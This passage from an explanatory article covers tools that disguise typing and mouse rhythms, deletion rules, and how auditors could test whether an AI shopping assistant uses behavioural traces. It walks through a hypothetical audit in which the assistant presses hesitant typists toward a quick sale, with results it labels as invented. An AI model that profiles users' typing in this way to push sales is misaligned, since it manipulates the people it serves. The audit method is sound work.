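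A second method discarded the real intervals and generated new ones. It protected passphrases better, cutting the identification rate to 33% with an average delay of 24 milliseconds. On free writing, it cut the rate to 18%, but only with an average delay of 3.8 seconds.

The classifier in these tests was trained on delayed typing, a sensible precaution because a tracker can adapt to a popular privacy tool. *SEBA* (2024), a method for testing tools that disguise biometric data, also assumes an attacker who knows which tool a person uses and its settings. A tool that works only against a classifier trained on normal typing may fail once the tracker retrains it on disguised typing.

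Monaco turned the idea into *kloak*, a free Linux tool now maintained by the developers of Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system. By default it delays each event by up to 100 milliseconds, which reduces identification by 20 to 30%, according to its documentation. The delays disguise a person's usual typing rhythm but don't make it resemble anyone else's, so a lone user may stand out. Kloak also doesn't hide writing style or editing habits.

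Releasing keys at fixed intervals would not solve this. A reply in *Adding defenses against keystroke and mouse stylometry into TBB* (2020), a Tor Project developer discussion, points out that a fixed interval hides little from an observer if only one key falls within it. The developer gave such defences a low priority until somebody demonstrated a plausible attack.

Hiding who is typing can still leave other traits exposed. In *Preventing keystroke based identification in open data sets*, Leinonen, Ihantola and Hellas (2017) altered typing data from programming students until it no longer identified them accurately. The altered data could still be used to infer how much programming experience they had. The researchers wanted that result because it lets universities share useful data, but it also suggests that hiding a user's identity this way may not stop an assistant from judging their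 expertise.

### Noise in the cursor's path

Leiva and colleagues built a similar defence for the mouse, a Chrome extension. It inserts a false pointer position between each pair of real ones, a tiny distance away. Noise of a quarter of a pixel was enough to reduce their classifier to chance, with an AUC of about 0.5 for both age and gender.

The protection mostly disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier on noisy paths. Its AUC rose to 0.61 for age and 0.63 for gender, compared with 0.71 and 0.65 on the original data. The method had almost no effect on the retrained classifier for gender, and the test set was too small to measure the benefit for age precisely, although the researchers call the method robust.

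A tracker may not need to retrain. Browsers label script-generated events as "untrusted", and the extension adds false positions without changing the real ones, so a website could discard the untrusted events and recover the original path. Leiva and colleagues found no major tracking company doing this in 2021, but expected it to happen. They planned a version of the extension that would run in the operating system so that the browser would trust its events.

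### Deleting traces and keeping them from the model

Quick deletion limits what a company can learn by averaging. With only the latest 50 keystrokes and the same 50-millisecond noise, the error in the average is about seven milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond difference is hard to see. Deletion also protects old traces from leaks and from classifiers that don't exist yet. But a company can delete every keystroke and still keep a running average, which needs only a total and a count. Scores, backups and copies held by analytics firms can survive as well. A deletion rule therefore has to cover what the company calculated from the trace. Deletion may also remove evidence that a user needs to challenge a judgement.

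If the app keeps timing, typing or cursor data, it can leave that data, and any guesses based on it, out of the assistant's prompt and memory. The model can then judge users only by what they write, though separate software could still use their typing rhythm to set a price.

Training is the hardest stage to check. A behavioural trace can shape a model without appearing in a prompt if the developer uses it to score replies, as Meta did when it rewarded replies that users answered within ten minutes. Deleting the records afterwards doesn't undo what the model learned from them. The cleanest solution is to leave these traces out of both the training examples and the scoring, though the developer then loses an easy way to measure whether people found an answer useful.

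### Testing an assistant with paired traces

Outsiders can test whether traces affect an assistant by sending it identical text with different traces. Suppose auditors open 80 new accounts, arranged in 40 pairs, and use each to ask a shopping assistant, "Are these headphones worth $240?" In each pair, one account replays the keystrokes of a fluent typist and the other those of someone who hesitates and corrects mistakes. Both messages take the same total time and arrive together, so the server can't tell them apart by reply latency or the time of day. Reviewers who don't know which account hesitated then judge whether each answer presses for a quick sale. Invented results might look like this:

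| Answers that press for a quick sale | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22 |
| Both | 6 |
| Only the hesitant account's | 10 |
| Only the fluent account's | 2 |

Language models often answer the same question differently, so some pairs would differ by chance. If the trace had no effect, each of the 12 pairs that differ would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is:

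2 × (66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 3.9%

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11 or 12 heads in 12 tosses, and 4,096 is the number of possible sequences. This is decent evidence that the trace matters, but auditors should repeat the test before accusing anyone. They could also run the same test on prices and discounts, and run a separate test in which only the reply latency differs.

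A null result would be harder to interpret. An assistant that changed its answer in one pair out of 20 would still give matching answers in all 40 pairs about 13% of the time (0.95^40). The assistant might also use traces only after learning a person's normal rhythm over several weeks, which a test with new accounts would miss. The company might apply them only to certain products or a small group of users, or save them for later advertising. If the company recognised the auditors' software as a bot, it might treat every account in the test alike. A device that imitates a physical keyboard would reduce that risk, because the browser would mark its events as trusted.

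### Inspecting prompts and the model's internal state

Auditors can learn more by reading the prompt. Vekaria and colleagues found a timestamp in one assistant's prompt by decrypting the traffic that left the browser. If the company assembles the prompt on its own servers, auditors need the company's cooperation or a legal power to see it. Asking the model what its prompt contains is unreliable, since it may have been instructed not to disclose it.

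Auditors also need to trace each field back to its source. Someone who inspected only the second of the two prompts in *ExPerT* would see the word "expert" but no sign that typing had contributed to it. A field called "preferred tone" could hide a judgement about stress in the same way.

Researchers with access to a language model's internal state can test whether it encodes a user's trait, such as expertise. As the model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers collect these numbers from conversations with people whose trait they know and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the trait from them. If the probe also works on new people, the information is present in the model.

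A probe that correctly predicts people's expertise may be relying on information from their words rather than their typing. Researchers can check by replacing each person's timings with someone else's while keeping the text the same. If the probe's prediction changes with the timings, the model is using them. Researchers can then alter the relevant numbers inside the model to see whether this information affects its answers. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the model may encode the trait in a form too complex for the probe to read.

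### The conflict with fraud detection and bot screening

Banks and websites use many of the same signals to keep intruders out. Monaco and Tappert report that one company, BehavioSec, checked more than 1.5 billion transactions by 15 million people at 20 banks in 2015, partly by how those people typed. Such a system may classify a customer who turns on random delays as a thief, or noisy pointer movements as a bot's. Leiva and colleagues therefore keep the default noise low and let users switch it off for chosen sites, such as their bank's, which then receive the full trace.

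Obfuscation can also improve security. Someone who records a person's typing rhythm can imitate it to pass a typing check, and random delays make the rhythm harder to copy. Condrey cites earlier work in which forged timing fooled five typing-check classifiers at least 99.8% of the time, so banks have reason not to rely on typing alone.

Checking a customer's typing on their own device would keep the keystroke data private, but an intruder who controlled the device could fake the result. A bank that needs the raw timings on its server could confine them to a separate security system, delete them after a short period and release only "match" or "no match". The systems that run its shopping offers and AI assistant would never receive the keystroke data, and an auditor could check that no field passed it to them.
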